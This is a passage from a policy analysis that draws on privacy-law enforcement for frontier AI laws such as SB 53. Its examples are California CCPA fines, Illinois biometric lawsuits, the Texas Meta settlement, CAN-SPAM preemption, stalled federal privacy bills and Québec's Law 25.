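| Lyft | October 2026 | $1.8 million | Attorney general | No way to opt out inside the app |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | CalPrivacy | Opt-out signals and cookie controls did not work |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | CalPrivacy | Ignored opt-out signals |

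The fines are small for the companies involved. FedEx, for example, takes in the amount of its fine in less than twenty minutes. But the orders also require companies to change their practices, which may matter more. FedEx has to list its tracking technologies and test its opt-outs every quarter, according to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). The clothing company Filson, which could not afford a multimillion-dollar fine, must stop passing data from people's devices to advertising companies until it can certify that it complies, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

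SB 53 gives California no such power over an AI developer. Hertz paid more for ignoring a browser setting than OpenAI could owe for a single breach of its safety framework. The state also has no agency for frontier AI comparable to CalPrivacy, which assigned two technologists to each of the Hertz and FedEx cases. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, mainly handles earthquakes and wildfires.

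### What private lawsuits added in Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and customers worried that it would sell their prints. The law requires companies to publish a policy on how long they keep fingerprints, face scans and similar data, and to get written consent before collecting them. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if it was careless and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose.

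Illinois's biometric privacy law had little effect for years, until lawyers noticed that it set fixed payments and that the groups of potential plaintiffs were enormous. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself, in a case about a theme park that had taken a teenager's thumbprint. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over software that suggested names for faces in photos, and about 1.6 million people in Illinois filed claims. Google later paid $100 million over a similar feature.

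The Illinois act had effects well beyond the state. In November 2021 Facebook shut down its face recognition system and promised to delete the face templates of more than a billion people worldwide. The company cited wider concerns and uncertainty about regulation, so the lawsuit was probably one of several reasons. The act's effect on Clearview AI, which had built a database of faces from the internet, is clearer. To settle a suit that the American Civil Liberties Union brought under the act, the company agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to the database to most private businesses nationwide.

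Other companies kept products out of Illinois. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognises faces, and in 2018 Google withheld a feature that matched selfies to paintings. Nobody has pulled a frontier model from a state over a safety law. The Illinois cases suggest that a developer could do so if the state's penalties were large enough and the product was small enough to give up, though it would lose far more by withdrawing its main chatbot than Sony lost by not selling Aibo in Illinois.

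Private lawsuits also exposed companies to such large damages that the legislature eventually weakened the law. The restaurant chain White Castle had workers scan their fingerprints to use its computers. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, or nearly $1.8 million each. The court suggested that legislators address the size of the damages, and in August 2024 Governor Pritzker signed an amendment under which a person can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind. Under the amendment, the same workers could claim between $9.5 million and $47.5 million in total for the company's collection of their prints. The legislature kept the right to sue, and damages of $1,000 or more per person still give lawyers a reason to take cases.

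Texas has had a biometric law since 2009 that only the attorney general can enforce. No attorney general sued under it until 2022, when the state brought a case against Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. Officials can therefore be as formidable as private lawyers if they act and the penalties are high enough (up to $25,000 per violation in Texas). But private lawsuits allow a law to be enforced even when the attorney general isn't interested.

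The frontier AI laws rely almost entirely on officials for enforcement, and their penalties are much smaller than those in Texas. Meta's settlement there was more than 450 times the largest single fine under any of the three laws.

Copying the Illinois biometric act wouldn't work well for AI, because a missing risk assessment has no particular victim to whom a court could award $1,000. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure on toxic chemicals, is a closer model. It lets anyone sue a business that fails to warn people about certain chemicals, if officials have had 60 days' notice and have not taken up the case, and gives the person who sues a quarter of the penalty. Under a similar rule, the Midas Project could itself have sued OpenAI over its missing risk tiers. Developers could reasonably object, because Proposition 65 has also encouraged lawyers to sue for easy settlements and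 businesses to put warnings on nearly everything.

State legislators know how strongly businesses resist private lawsuits. In 2024 Vermont's governor vetoed a privacy bill partly because it allowed some of these suits. In June 2026 the Massachusetts House voted 146 to 0 for a bill that would let individuals sue in some cases (WBUR, *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill*, 2026). By October the bill still wasn't law, and the right to sue remained in dispute (Suresh, *To maximize consumer protection*, 2026).

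### Congress overrode one state law and has stalled on the rest

At least once, Congress has overridden a state privacy rule before it took effect. In September 2003 California banned unsolicited commercial email to people who had not agreed to receive it, and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. On 16 December 2003 President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which allows such email until the recipient opts out and gives ordinary recipients no right to sue. The act took effect on 1 January 2004, the day the California ban was due to start. It spares state laws against false or deceptive messages, so more than thirty states kept parts of their spam laws but lost the rest.

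A federal preemption clause modelled on CAN-SPAM would probably preserve the frontier laws' ban on misleading statements about risk, but not their requirement to publish a framework. Congress passed CAN-SPAM when a strict state spam law was about to take effect. That law had no regulator or track record, and few companies had already paid to comply with it. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws are in the same position this month, though no federal bill is close to passing.

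Congress has tried and failed to override state laws on general privacy. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have replaced most of them with a fairly strict national law. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, as Fitzgerald recalls, but it never reached the floor. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it didn't match California's protections. In 2024 the chairs of the House and Senate commerce committees tried again with the American Privacy Rights Act. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes a privacy lawyer who attributes some of these failures to lawmakers from California and other states who opposed preemption. In 2024, House Republican leaders also disliked letting individuals sue, and a committee cancelled its vote at the last minute.

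Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the current bill, the SECURE Data Act, on 21 April 2026. Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, is a co-sponsor. The SECURE Data Act would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions, which IAPP expects would override state consumer privacy laws and data broker registries. It would not allow private lawsuits, and companies would get 45 days to fix a violation before officials could act. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency* supports the bill and describes it as close to what most states already have, with California as the exception.

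At a subcommittee hearing in June, Republicans wanted one national standard and Democrats defended the states' stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that most earlier federal privacy laws set minimum standards and that states hadn't rushed to exceed them, which is a useful answer to people who expect chaos if states can go further than federal law. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) showed no formal action on the bill after April. In September, Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a general privacy law this year was "vanishingly small". The bill will lapse with this Congress in January, and a Democratic majority is unlikely to revive it in this form.

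The same disagreement over whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state laws has held up the AI preemption bills. In privacy, it has lasted for the eight years since the CCPA. More states have passed privacy laws in that time, so more members of Congress have a home-state law that a ceiling could weaken.

### Québec kept its law when Ottawa's bill died

Québec is the best comparison outside the United States. It has regulated how private companies handle personal data since 1993, seven years before Canada's parliament did. In September 2021 its legislature passed a much stricter version, Law 25, and phased it in over three years. Law 25 stayed in force when Canada's federal privacy and AI bill died in January 2025.

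Since September 2023, Québec has required companies to tell people when they make a decision about them entirely by automated means. If asked, a company must explain which personal information it used and the main reasons for the decision, and let the person put their case to a member of staff who can review it. Fines can reach C$25 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Colorado kept similar duties when it rewrote its AI law, but Québec's penalties for large companies are much heavier.

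Canadian federal law made this easier. The federal government can exempt companies from its privacy act for what they do inside a province whose law is "substantially similar", and it has done so for Québec. Provinces also have broad constitutional power over ordinary business dealings. Québec's law is therefore good evidence that a province can keep regulating when a national bill collapses, but little evidence about whether it could do so if the national government tried to stop it. No study seems to have compared companies in Québec with those in provinces without the duty, so it is also unclear how much companies have changed their automated decisions. The duty covers decisions about individuals, such as loan refusals, but not the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon.

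### What carries over to frontier AI

No state appears to have repealed a general privacy law, and the number of these laws has grown in most years since 2018. That is a good sign that state frontier AI laws will last, especially since legislators in both parties passed the privacy laws. But the privacy laws spread to Republican states in a form that industry had helped to write and without a president lobbying against them, advantages that Utah's frontier AI bill lacked.

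SB 53 is now the model for state AI laws, as Virginia's law was for state privacy laws. If the pattern holds, the next few states will enact something close to SB 53, and states that already have a law will tighten it later. Illinois's audit requirement fits this pattern only partly, because Illinois went further than SB 53 in its first attempt.

The first CCPA settlement came a little over two years after enforcement began, which is a reason not to read too much into SB 53's first year without a fine. If California has still fined nobody under SB 53 by the end of 2028, a slow start like the CCPA's will no longer explain it.

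Enforcement will also be harder for AI. Anyone with a browser can check whether Hertz obeys an opt-out signal, and that is how the Consumer Reports volunteers and researchers caught other companies. Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a framework or a risk tier, but not whether it ran the tests or ran them properly, so state officials will probably start with missing documents. Developers would then have good reason to publish everything on time, but much less reason to test well.

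The number of states with a law also matters in Congress. A federal ceiling could override general privacy laws in 23 states. The three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, have 95 of the 435 House seats, and some of their members, including Obernolte, want a ceiling. The frontier laws therefore have fewer natural defenders than the privacy laws, so a fourth or fifth state that copied SB 53 would help protect them even if it added no new requirements for developers.
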